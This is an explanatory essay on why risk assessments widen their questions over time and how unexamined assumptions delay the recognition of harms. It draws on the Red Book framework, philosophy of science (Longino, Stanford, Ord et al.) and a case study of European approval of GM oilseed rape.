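# Why scientific risk assessments keep widening their questions, and how hidden assumptions delay the recognition of new risks

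## What a risk assessment asks and what it takes for granted

A risk assessment is a procedure for working out what harm a product or technology might do, to whom, and how likely that harm is. Governments use risk assessments to decide whether to allow pesticides, medicines, food additives and industrial chemicals, and AI developers have begun to run evaluations with a similar purpose. Every assessment has to be limited to certain questions, because there is too much to test. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), researchers had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances for a single kind of harm, cancer. But officials have often presented their current list of questions as complete, then lengthened it after an accident, a critic's objection or new research exposed something they had taken for granted. Regulators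 and sociologists of science have argued for decades about why this keeps happening.

### Four steps and a moss spray

Most official assessments follow the four steps laid down in the 1983 report, known in the field as the Red Book. EPA, the US environmental regulator, still says its own framework reflects that report. In Europe, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) made the same sequence part of food law. This section uses the names for the steps given in *Steps of risk assessment*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and illustrates them with an invented product, a spray that kills moss on garden paths.

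1. Hazard identification: what kinds of harm can the spray cause? The assessors feed the active ingredient to rats and find liver damage at high doses.
2. Hazard characterisation, which the Red Book calls dose-response assessment: how much does it take? The rats stay healthy at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The assessors divide by 100, to allow for differences between rats and people and between one person and another, and arrive at a limit of 0.1 milligrams.
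3. Exposure assessment: how much reaches people? A gardener takes in 0.002 milligrams per kilogram on a day of spraying.
4. Risk characterisation: what do the dose and the limit amount to together? The gardener's dose is one fiftieth of the limit, so the assessors conclude that the spray is safe.

Now suppose that rain washes the spray into a pond at the end of the path, where it kills the tadpoles. The arithmetic was correct, but the safe dose, the gardener's intake and the fiftyfold margin all concern human livers, and more careful work on them would only have improved the estimate of that risk. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the Red Book chapter that defines the steps, makes it fairly clear that the later steps depend on the earlier ones. An assessment may stop at hazard identification if the assessors find no adverse effect, and risk characterisation adds no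 scientific knowledge to what the earlier steps supplied.

Exposure assessors can find new victims of a harm already on the list by thinking of other conditions in which people might use a product. The same chapter gives the example of a solvent with a toxic vapour, which one person uses outdoors and another in a small, badly ventilated room. But if a harm is not on the list, somebody has to go back to hazard identification and add it.

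### The terms, on the same example

The *question set* of an assessment, also called its scope, consists of the harms, causal pathways, conditions and time spans that the assessors set out to examine. For the moss spray, it covers one species, one organ, one day's dose and a gardener who follows the instructions. A *causal pathway* is the chain of events by which a product could lead to harm. For example, rain could wash the spray into a pond, where it kills tadpoles. Assessors choose the protected values, the pathways and the questions in a first step called *problem formulation*. This step often gets little attention because the choices can look like preliminaries to the science.

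*Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously* (Felt, Wynne and colleagues, 2007), a report by an expert group to the European Commission, shows how much the choice of questions can exclude. Suppose officials base a decision on the finding that a nuclear power station will cause one accidental death a year per million people exposed. According to the group, they have already chosen to count only human lives, ignore radioactive waste and leave aside other ways of making the same electricity. This is slightly overstated, since another office may deal with the waste under another law. Narrow questions do damage when no other procedure covers what they omit, and when people take "we found no harm of the kinds we looked for" to mean "there is no harm".

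A *comparator* is the existing practice or product that assessors compare with a new one to decide whether the new one is acceptable. The moss spray may look like an improvement if it would replace bleach, even counting the harm to tadpoles, but it looks much worse if it would replace a stiff brush. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 essay in Nature, Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, distinguished four questions: what is safest, whether something is safe, whether it is tolerable, and whether it is worse than what we have now. Assessors often ask the last question as a matter of routine, which can let a new product pass because it is no worse than a flawed existing one.

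A *background assumption* is a belief that assessors need to get from their evidence to their conclusion, but do not themselves test. The moss spray assessment depends on the assumptions that rats resemble people and that the spray stays on the path. The Red Book committee knew about assumptions like the first. It described them as bridges that assessors build where the science is incomplete, listed the points where cancer assessments need them, and asked agencies to write down why they chose one over another. The second assumption is harder to deal with because the assessors may not have noticed that they believe it. Felt and colleagues make a similar distinction between assumptions that people hold as open questions and convictions that nobody recognises as assumptions until events refute them.

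### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance, indeterminacy and ambiguity

Everyday English uses the word "uncertainty" for several different situations. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, distinguished four of them in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (Wynne, 1992). The definitions below follow his later restatement in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (Wynne, 2019).

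*Risk*, in the strict sense, means that assessors know both the possible effects and their probabilities, so they can multiply probability by consequence (R = p × C). Road safety statistics come close to this. If a coach company has one fatal crash in every 20 million journeys, and such a crash kills three people on average, the risk is 0.15 deaths per million journeys.

*Uncertainty* means that assessors know the possible effects but not their probabilities. Chemicals that cause cancer in animals are the standard example. Regulators worry about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The largest animal study the Red Book committee knew of used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1 per cent. To estimate the risk below the tested doses, assessors have to extend a curve fitted to the data. Several curves fit about equally well but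 diverge, perhaps by a lot, in the range of risks that regulators worry about.

*Ignorance* means that assessors do not know some of the key effects, and so cannot ask the right questions. Stirling's example is the family of chemicals that includes the old refrigerants and spray-can propellants. They seemed inert and benign, and scientists were late to recognise that they were damaging the ozone layer. More precise toxicity tests would not have helped, because the damage was not caused by toxicity.

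*Indeterminacy* is the hardest of Wynne's terms to define. It means that knowledge holds under particular conditions, that people forget those conditions and apply the knowledge elsewhere, and that human behaviour helps to determine whether the conditions hold. For example, a safety valve's failure rate depends partly on how well people maintain the plant, even though it looks like a property of the valve. No laboratory can measure what a future owner will spend on maintenance. Felt and colleagues extend the term to cover how prior commitments shape what researchers find. Wynne's narrower meaning is more useful for following particular cases.

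Stirling added *ambiguity*, where people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. When Shell proposed to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the Atlantic, one could ask how dangerous that one structure would be on the seabed. According to Felt and colleagues, the opponents were instead asking what would follow if 400 or more other rigs, and radioactive waste as well, were also dumped at sea. Better data on the Brent Spar alone could not have settled that disagreement.

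With ambiguity in place, Stirling could arrange four of the terms by two kinds of knowledge.

| | Possible outcomes clear and agreed | Possible outcomes unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well founded** | risk | ambiguity |
| **Probabilities not well founded** | uncertainty | ignorance |

Indeterminacy has no cell of its own, which is a loss because it describes how a case can look like plain risk and turn out to be something else. Real cases also mix the categories. Stirling reviewed 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, many of which reported little or no uncertainty. Each study belonged in the top left cell when read alone, but the set did not, because the results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

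### Acknowledged and denied ignorance

Everyone is ignorant of something, so ignorance alone is not a fault in an assessment, but assessors can respond to it differently. Under *acknowledged ignorance*, they say that their questions may have missed something and act accordingly, by monitoring the product after approval, keeping alternatives available, or requiring larger benefits before accepting the risk of surprises. Under *denied ignorance*, they present their set of questions as complete, so the failure to find a risk is taken as evidence that none exists.

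Wynne quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001 that shows the difference. Members of a UK government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee that assessed releases of genetically modified (GM) organisms whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns. The chair asked which unknowns they meant. The commission replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and suggested that the committee's advice to ministers include a warning that they might exist. The chair refused, saying that scientists have to be specific.

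The chair's position has some merit, because a committee cannot test for an unnamed effect, and a worry that applies equally to every product is no reason to reject a particular one. But the commission had asked only for a sentence in the advice, and that sentence needed no specifics. A critic selected the extract from a longer meeting, so it shows that this kind of denial occurs but gives little indication of how common it is. Stirling, in *Uncertainty*, blames the denial on political pressure to justify decisions, while Wynne thinks that institutions believe their legitimacy depends on appearing to be in control. Either explanation could be true even if the scientists were entirely honest.

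### The two claims

The *widening claim* is that question sets tend to gain more harms, pathways, conditions and time spans over the years than they lose. Felt and colleagues assert this in a footnote, writing that the agenda of risk assessment is "continually revised and expanded" as critics point out ignorance that officials had denied. They give assessments of GM organisms as an example but do not provide a count of cases.

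The Red Book's own history fits the claim, though. According to its introduction, earlier US programmes dealt mainly with poisoning and other acute effects, and agencies turned to cancer and other chronic diseases only in the 1970s. The framework that followed still covered only human health, so it would have excluded the tadpoles. The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* appeared a decade later. The scope therefore widened twice in about twenty years, and the institution that wrote the framework documented both extensions. A proper test of the claim would also have to count the questions that agencies dropped.

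The *delay claim*, which is more contentious, is that assessors add some questions later than existing knowledge would have allowed, because an unexamined assumption made the questions look pointless. The rival explanation is that the knowledge did not yet exist. For cancer, the Red Book committee mostly gives this rival explanation, citing a shift in public priorities, more reliable animal tests, and instruments that began to detect chemicals at concentrations earlier methods missed. If that explanation is complete, hidden assumptions caused little of the delay, and nobody could have added the questions much sooner.

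After the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the sheep-grazing hills of the English Lake District. Government scientists announced that there would be no problem. They expected sheep to take in the caesium once, from the surface of the grass, before rain washed it into the soil and the soil trapped it. According to Felt and colleagues, caesium behaves that way in alkaline clay, but the hilltops are peat. Lambs turned out to be contaminated above the European limit, and restrictions on moving and selling sheep hit the farmers hard. The scientists then predicted when the contamination would end. When it lasted longer than predicted, they moved the date but kept their assumption about the soil.

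Researchers had already reported in the 1960s that caesium behaves differently in peaty soils, in the annual reports of a British public research council among other places, but the people who needed this knowledge did not have it. Had this work not been published, the case would be an ordinary scientific surprise. Judging any proposed example of delay therefore requires finding out what people could have known at the time, and whether they had some reason other than habit for not asking.

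### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical argument can show that no finite list of questions covers every pathway, but not how fast lists grow or whether the missing items matter much.

Most of the evidence that hidden assumptions delay the recognition of risks comes from case studies, because only a detailed history records who believed what, and when. Their weakness is that the cases selected tend to be ones where something went wrong. The European Environment Agency drew its *Twelve late lessons* (2001), the first of which is to acknowledge ignorance as well as uncertainty and risk, from histories in which people missed or neglected early warnings. When an assessment's first questions were good enough, nobody holds an inquiry or writes its history. Case studies can therefore show how a delay works, but they are a poor guide to how often delays happen, and this applies even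 to GM crops in Europe, the best-documented case.

Legal texts are the clearest evidence that an official scope has changed, because they give exact dates and wording. But they do not show that practice changed as well. In *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy*, Van Zwanenberg argues that after the new European rules of 2001, the Commission and its advisers returned to something close to their old approach.

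Researchers can use field data to check whether a new question was worth adding to a risk assessment, since some additions will turn out to be false alarms. But they collect data on effects that someone has already thought of, so the data are little help in finding the questions that are still missing.

Researchers can isolate a cause by experiment, for instance by removing items from a list and counting how many people notice. But participants usually work on a small task for a short time, whereas a regulatory committee has months, specialists and a legal duty, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to committees.

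Incident reports are useful because a single occurrence proves that a pathway exists, whatever the assessors had assumed. They are no good for estimating rates, because many incidents go unreported and the organisation that had the accident often writes the report.

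## Theoretical arguments that no list of questions is complete

Researchers have also argued on general grounds that any list of questions will have gaps, even one drawn up by an able and honest committee. Two of the best-known arguments come from philosophers who were thinking about scientific theories rather than pesticides, so it is not obvious how much of their reasoning applies to risk assessment. The third argument is a short calculation about catastrophic risks.

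### Longino on shared assumptions

The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. For example, the data may be a correlation, while the hypothesis is that one thing causes the other. Logic alone cannot get a scientist from the data to the hypothesis, because the hypothesis contains something the data do not. Scientists cross the gap with background assumptions, so the same data can be evidence for different hypotheses in different contexts.

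The data in the moss spray assessment show that some rats stayed healthy at 10 milligrams. This is evidence that gardeners are safe if the assessors assume that rats and people break down the chemical in similar ways, but it is hardly evidence about gardeners if they assume that people turn the chemical into something more toxic.

Longino argues that criticism from people with different points of view stops scientists from assuming whatever suits them. Colleagues can easily spot an assumption that only one scientist holds, but when a whole community shares an assumption, nobody in it has much reason to bring it up. She sets four conditions for criticism to work. There must be public forums for it, and the community must change its beliefs in response, not merely tolerate dissent. Critics need publicly recognised standards to appeal to. Members must also have equal intellectual authority,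 so that a consensus does not come from political or economic power or from leaving people out. Under these conditions, Longino argues, no set of background assumptions would dominate just because everybody held it or nobody could see it, though she doesn't claim that such assumptions would disappear altogether.

Critics used the forum they had at the London meeting about unknown unknowns, but the chair did not take up their points. The scientists who misjudged the Lake District caesium seem to have had no critic who knew about peat and whose objections they had to answer.

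Longino's condition about standards can also work against her purpose. She writes that standards limit the criticisms a community must address to those that affect its goals. A committee whose goal is to protect human health could therefore dismiss a question about tadpoles and still meet the condition. People may criticise the standards too, but only by appealing to other standards that the community holds fixed for the time being.

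Most of the philosophical replies concern the first step, from data to hypotheses. John Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general thesis that evidence never settles the choice of theory is little more than speculation, based on an impoverished account of how scientists reason from evidence. Larry Laudan made a related complaint, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. He argued that people who draw dramatic conclusions from the thesis have shown only that many hypotheses are logically compatible with the data, not that these hypotheses are equally reasonable under the rules of good reasoning that scientists have besides deductive logic. The encyclopedia's counter-reply is that W. V. Quine, who made the thesis famous, counted those rules among the beliefs that people may revise.

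This dispute matters less for risk assessment than it might seem, since assessors don't need to have read Quine to assess a pesticide.

If Norton and Laudan are right that good reasoning usually picks out one hypothesis, the caesium scientists could have rejected their belief about the soil. But they would have had to notice it first, and Longino's point is that people who share an assumption often don't notice it. Her claim is also empirical, and her argument does not show how often outsiders catch something important or how often they are wrong.

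*Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* argues that Longino's account ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism. If so, a regulator who wanted to give critics equal standing would have to defend that choice on political as well as scientific grounds.

### Stanford on unconceived alternatives

Outside critics can only point out what somebody has thought of, but Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, is concerned with ideas that nobody has had yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill, who had already written in the nineteenth century that there are probably a thousand possible hypotheses that our minds are unfitted to conceive. The physicist Pierre Duhem later pointed out that an experiment ruling out light as a stream of particles would not prove that light is a wave, because light might be something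 else.

In a simple mathematical version of the argument, infinitely many curves fit the data, however many points researchers collect. If a curve f(x) passes through n data points, so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for every value of c, because the added term is zero at each point. Most of these curves are silly, though, and Stanford focuses instead on rivals that scientists would have taken seriously.

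He criticizes a form of reasoning called eliminative inference, in which scientists list the rival theories, rule out all but one, and conclude that the remaining one is true. This is reliable only if the list contains all the plausible rivals. Officials reason in much the same way when they assess a product by ruling out each listed harm and conclude that it is safe.

*Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Samuel Ruhmkorff, 2011) summarises Stanford's main evidence, which comes from nineteenth-century biology. Darwin thought that parents' features directly cause their offspring's features, and did not consider that the genetic material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one hereditary unit might depend on its relations to others. August Weismann did not conceive of a process by which specialised cells could each keep a full copy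 of the hereditary information. Stanford counts these ideas as serious alternatives because later biologists accepted them all. He suggests that this failure to think of alternatives may be a general feature of human thinking, which psychologists can study in the laboratory by leaving items off a list.

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith both objected in 2008 that Stanford had shown the limits of three individuals, not of science. His cases cover about 25 years, when the community of biologists was small, and other scientists supplied the missing ideas fairly soon. Ruhmkorff adds that being bad at thinking of alternative theories does not show that such alternatives exist. Stanford's sample is also biased, because all his cases involve theories that biologists have since replaced, so each had a serious alternative. Nobody can supply a theory known to have no serious alternative left.

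In reply, Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, accepts that scientific communities are now larger and better connected, but argues that they have become more conservative. Gentleman amateurs could pursue whatever they liked, while modern scientists depend on colleagues for jobs and grants. He cites an experiment by Resch and colleagues (2000), in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments higher than equally strong invented studies of unorthodox ones. He also cites Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, in which freer exchange of information speeds up agreement but makes agreement on a mistake more likely. This is decent evidence of a bias against unorthodox ideas, but showing that scientists today miss more than Darwin's contemporaries did would require some count of what each group missed.

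P. D. Magnus (2009) takes the middle position that unconceived alternatives explain why science falls short when it does, but affect only some theories. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Finnur Dellsén argues that how likely scientists are to have missed a rival theory depends on social and historical factors, including the structure of the scientific community and how much time has passed. This seems right. In risk assessment, a small committee may spend a few months on a chemical that has existed for a few years, so Stanford's worry could be serious there even if it fails for well-established physics.

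However, his argument gives little support to the claim that hidden assumptions delay the recognition of new risks, because nobody can add a pathway that nobody has thought of. The caesium case is different, since the facts about peat had already been published. Matthew Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, proposes handling this difference by asking what scientists in a given role have a duty to consider. Nobody could blame the government's scientists for missing an undiscovered property of caesium, but one might reasonably expect them to check the type of soil where the sheep grazed.

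### The chance that the assessment is flawed

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give its probability on condition that their own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually care about is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

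where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose that assessors put the risk from a chemical plant at 1 in a million, that their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100.

1. The sound case contributes 1/1,000,000 × 999/1,000, or about 1 in a million.
2. The flawed case contributes 1/100 × 1/1,000, or 10 in a million.
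3. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the assessors' figure, and about 91 per cent of it comes from the possible flaw.

More careful work within the argument would barely lower the total risk in this example. If the assessors showed that the risk was 1 in 10 million, assuming a sound argument, the total would fall only from 11 to about 10.1 in a million. If someone instead checked the argument and halved the chance of a flaw, the total would fall to about 6 in a million. Correcting for possible flaws matters mainly when the stated risk is tiny. If the assessors had estimated a risk of 1 in 10, the corrected figure would still be almost exactly 1 in 10.

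The formula covers a forgotten pathway only if X is broad enough to include the harm it leads to. If X means "the spray damages a gardener's liver", the formula does not count dead tadpoles, however much allowance one makes for flaws.

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues first look at how often journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also use hospital dosing errors, which affect roughly 1 to 2 per cent of administrations even though lives are at stake, and conclude that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable. These figures come from fields far removed from chemical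 plants, but they make it hard to believe that anyone's argument has only a one in a billion chance of being wrong.

Assessors can also ask separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model was inadequate. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

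The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for their main case, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Yet the total risk depends heavily on this chance. If it is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the chemical plant's total drops to 1.1 in a million, and the possibility of a flaw adds little to that total.

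An earlier accelerator in the United States, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, shows why the number could be small. Its safety report relied on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere, over a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, after the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so the machine was apparently safe even though the original argument was wrong.

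*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI risk and the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, defends using such rough numbers, arguing that people who have to choose have nothing better and that doing nothing is also a choice. That is fair, but it supports testing whether the decision changes across a range of values more than it supports any single total. The formula is most useful for checking extreme claims. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would produce a disastrous black hole. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much larger that the figure is almost useless as a measure of the risk.

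A second, independent argument makes a risk assessment much more reliable. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Similarly, the physicists who assessed the LHC argued that any black hole would decay at once and, in case that was wrong, that old dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous. But two arguments that share a background assumption can both fail if that assumption is false, and by Longino's reasoning, shared assumptions are the ones people are least likely to notice.

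### How much evidence is enough

These arguments leave open how hard assessors should look for a harm before they stop. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends partly on values. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and the worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence should be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal ingredient should require much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

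Let p be the probability that a product is harmful, N the loss from approving it if it is harmful (a false negative), and F the loss from banning it if it is harmless (a false positive). Approval has the lower expected loss when p × N is less than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is below F / (F + N). If the two mistakes are equally bad, officials should approve any product that is less than 50% likely to be harmful. If a false negative is 99 times worse, they should approve only below 1%. Two people who weigh the mistakes differently can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it is sufficient.

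Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report the probability p and leave the decision to others. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that the judgement comes earlier. In one of her examples, a study of rats exposed to dioxin, pathologists had to decide whether borderline marks on slides of liver tissue were tumours. Anyone who wanted to avoid missing a cancer would count more of the marks as tumours, which would change the probability the scientists reported.

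Felt and colleagues complain that false negatives are systematically neglected, and they want assessors to discuss openly who has to prove what. But extra questions also produce false positives. If a harmless product goes through 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. People who want a longer list should explain how they would deal with these false alarms.

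### Two explanations of why lists grow

Even if every list is incomplete, that does not explain why officials add one question and not another. One explanation is *learning*, in which researchers discover a pathway and assessors then ask about it. Another is *value conflict*, in which people dispute what counts as harm or what the comparator should be, and a question that officials had regarded as irrelevant becomes relevant.

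| | Learning | Value conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **What comes just before a new question** | a research finding | a public or political dispute |
| **Countries with access to the same research** | add similar questions at about the same time | add different questions, depending on the dispute |
| **If studies then find no effect** | officials drop the question | the question may stay, or the dispute may move elsewhere |

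Ozone-depleting chemicals look like a case of learning, since their key effect was unknown. The Brent Spar dispute looks like a value conflict, because people could ask about the other rigs without any new discovery. Most cases probably mix the two. A dispute can lead a government to fund research that uncovers a pathway to harm, and a new finding can start a dispute. It is therefore most useful to look at the order of events, especially whether the finding was published before the dispute began. Les Levidow's work on GM crops in Europe helps here because he traced how disputes changed what regulators counted as harm.

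If assessments widened only because scientists learned more, assessors would add each question once the knowledge existed, and there would be no avoidable delay. But knowledge about caesium and peat sat unused until somebody complained, so learning is at best half of the explanation. Value conflict does not fully explain the rest, because the Lake District farmers and the government scientists agreed that contaminated lamb was bad. Longino's account fits this case better than either explanation alone, because effective criticism was missing.

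### The objection that there is always another question

Anyone can ask one more question about any product. A committee that has checked a spray's effect on tadpoles could go on to study newts, then newts in cold weather, then whether the cold makes newts easier for herons to catch. If an unasked question were enough to justify waiting, no committee could approve anything. It could not recommend leaving things as they are either, because there are also unasked questions about products already in use, such as bleach.

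The objection is correct but limited, and proponents of the incompleteness arguments largely accept it. According to Ruhmkorff, Stanford holds that the bare possibility of a rival theory is no reason to doubt an accepted one, so he looked for a historical record of failures. A regulator could do the same. If officials have repeatedly missed harms from one family of chemicals, they have a reason to be careful with the next member of that family that they do not have with products that lack such a record.

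Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer works for pencils but less well for a new chemical, where releasing it and not releasing it are not symmetrical.

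Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone could block anything by claiming a large enough disaster, because even tiny probabilities count when the stakes are high enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that this problem is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim there are far from tiny. That may be so, but the argument only covers disasters that somebody has already named and estimated the probability of, so it doesn't help with pathways that nobody has thought of.

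The same objection can also be raised against these arguments. Moti Mizrahi argues that people who accept Stanford's reasoning should not believe its conclusion, since there may be objections to it that nobody has conceived. Ord and colleagues calculate that doubt about their own method would reduce its correction to a risk estimate but not remove it. If a report gives a risk of 1 in a billion and their method would raise it to 1 in a million, then even with a 90 per cent chance that the method is wrong, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

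The most practical reply is that ignorance is more worrying for some products than for others. Felt and colleagues recommend that assessors look at how far a substance travels, how long it lasts and whether it builds up in living things, as proxies for harms that nobody can yet name. A chemical that lasts for decades has far more time to reach an unforeseen pathway than one that breaks down within a day. These proxies would have given the chair in London something specific to work with. The old refrigerants would have scored badly on persistence because they hardly reacted with anything, which was also why they seemed safe. Glass would score badly too, although it is harmless, so a bad score is usually a better reason to monitor a product or keep an alternative available than to refuse approval.

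## How the questions asked of two GM crops changed in the 1990s

Genetically modified crops in Europe are a good case for checking whether new findings or public disputes came first, because officials approved two of the crops and then reopened many of the questions within a few years. Les Levidow (2001), in *Precautionary uncertainty*, followed both crops, an oilseed rape and a maize, through the approval procedure. Levidow, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, drew on company applications, official decisions, letters between governments, and about thirty interviews with regulators, their advisers and company staff.

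Under a 1990 directive, a company applied to one member state for approval of a crop. If that state's regulators favoured the crop, they passed the application to the other states, which could object. The European Commission could then approve the crop for the whole European Union. Member states had to prevent "adverse effects", a term the legislators had left undefined. A scientist who chaired the environment group of the EU's Scientific Committee on Plants told Levidow that defining it was purely a scientific matter. An official in the Commission's environment department told him that it also took legal and political judgement, and the oilseed rape dispute suggests that the official was right.

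### The safety argument for oilseed rape

In 1994 the Belgian company Plant Genetic Systems applied to sell an oilseed rape that survives glufosinate, a herbicide that kills most plants. Farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The obvious worry was that the tolerance gene would spread to the weeds, since field mustard (*Brassica rapa*), a close relative of oilseed rape, often grows among the crop.

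The case for safety, as one can piece it together from Levidow's account, rested on four assumptions.

1. The crop and the weed rarely produce hybrids, and the hybrids are weak and mostly sterile.
2. The tolerance gene is costly to a plant, so tolerant weeds lose out wherever nobody sprays glufosinate.
3. Rape plants that come up in later crops and rape plants that grow wild outside the fields are separate populations.
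4. If tolerant weeds appear anyway, farmers can pull them up or kill them with another herbicide.

No single document contains the whole argument. The company's application covered the hybrids and the other herbicides, while scientists and regulators supplied the rest.

The most important assumption was that farmers could use another herbicide. This made tolerant weeds acceptable, so nobody needed to know how often they would arise. The UK, which handled the application, called such weeds in the fields "an agricultural problem" rather than an environmental one, and one of its advisers told Levidow that a weed is no problem if you can control it. Outside the fields, UK regulators thought environmental harm implausible because the gene would give no advantage without spraying.

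Denmark and Austria objected. Denmark gets its drinking water from groundwater and did not want a crop that might increase herbicide use, while Austria was committed to organic farming. Both asked for more evidence about hybrids. The Commission went ahead and made its first decision to approve the crop on 6 February 1996.

### What happened when researchers tested the assumptions

British evidence supported the assumption about hybrids. In a three-year study under simulated farm conditions, researchers found no hybrids between the crop and weeds, and a survey of weeds near fields found few or none. But much of the older knowledge came from plant breeders, who cross hybrids back with the crop to give it a useful trait from a weed. A hybrid that grows up among weeds, however, will mostly receive pollen from weeds.

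Field mustard has 20 chromosomes and the hybrid has 29 (Snow and Jorgensen, 1999, *Fitness costs associated with transgenic glufosinate tolerance introgressed from Brassica napus*). Nine of the hybrid's chromosomes have no partner, which tends to interfere with making pollen and seed. Each further cross with the weed tends to remove some of these unpaired chromosomes. Danish researchers reported in *Nature* on 7 March 1996, a month after the Commission's decision, that fertility recovered in these back-crosses and approached that of the weed. In the third generation, Snow and Jorgensen measured pollen fertility of 88 to 95 per cent, against 92 per cent in ordinary field mustard. They had chosen fertile plants to breed from, so the average escaped hybrid would probably be less fertile.

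The Danish result came a month too late, but regulators had already had two years to ask for the right cross. In 1994 Jørgensen and a colleague had published a paper on spontaneous hybrids between the crop and the weed, with the risk from genetically modified rape in its title, and Denmark was asking for more evidence about hybrids. In May 1998 the Scientific Committee on Plants still based its advice on the poor viability of hybrids and, on Levidow's reading, passed over the recovery in later generations.

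The assumption that glufosinate tolerance reduces a weed's seed production affects how long the gene is predicted to last. If 1 weed in 1,000 carries the gene and carriers produce 10 per cent fewer seeds than other weeds, only about 1 in 8,000 will carry it after 20 generations. If carriers produce just as many seeds, the proportion will stay at about 1 in 1,000 until somebody sprays glufosinate and kills the weeds without the gene.

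Snow and Jorgensen tested whether the gene reduced survival or reproduction in 457 third-generation plants from six families, about half of which carried it. Carriers survived as well as their siblings and produced about as many seeds, although in two families they produced fewer fruits. The plants were back-crossed weeds grown in indoor growth rooms and pollinated by captive bumblebees, so Levidow is wrong to describe the work as field tests of the crop. Ohio State University's press release on the experiment, *Genetically altered crops can produce tough hard to kill weeds* (1998), confirms that the plants faced none of the insects, disease or herbicide they would meet in a field. The experiment could therefore have missed a disadvantage that appears only under those conditions, and Snow and Jorgensen asked for field studies with different levels of competition.

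Still, they had expected the gene to handicap the plant little or not at all, because companies want high-yielding varieties and have no use for a gene that holds the plant back. Snow and Jorgensen called it a "widespread assumption" that a marketable tolerance gene would not be much of a handicap to field mustard. In November 2000, a year and a half after the full results came out in a journal, the Scientific Committee on Plants advised that the gene was unlikely to establish itself in weeds because of "reduced viability and competition", which implied roughly the opposite of what specialists had been assuming.

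### Two ministries and one population of plants

Oilseed rape sheds seed at harvest. Farmers call the plants that sprout in a later crop volunteers, and botanists call those on verges and waste ground feral. In Britain, according to Levidow, the Agriculture Ministry paid for research on volunteers because they compete with crops, and the Environment Ministry paid for research on feral plants because they might compete with wild flora. Neither ministry had an obvious reason to pay for a study of movement between the two groups of plants.

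When researchers at the Scottish Crop Research Institute did look, they found a constant exchange between agricultural and non-agricultural environments, through pollen and successive generations of plants. Other work found that some viable pollen travels up to 2 kilometres. A tolerance gene could therefore move from a field to a verge and back into a later crop on another farm, which made it hard to defend treating the two environments as separate.

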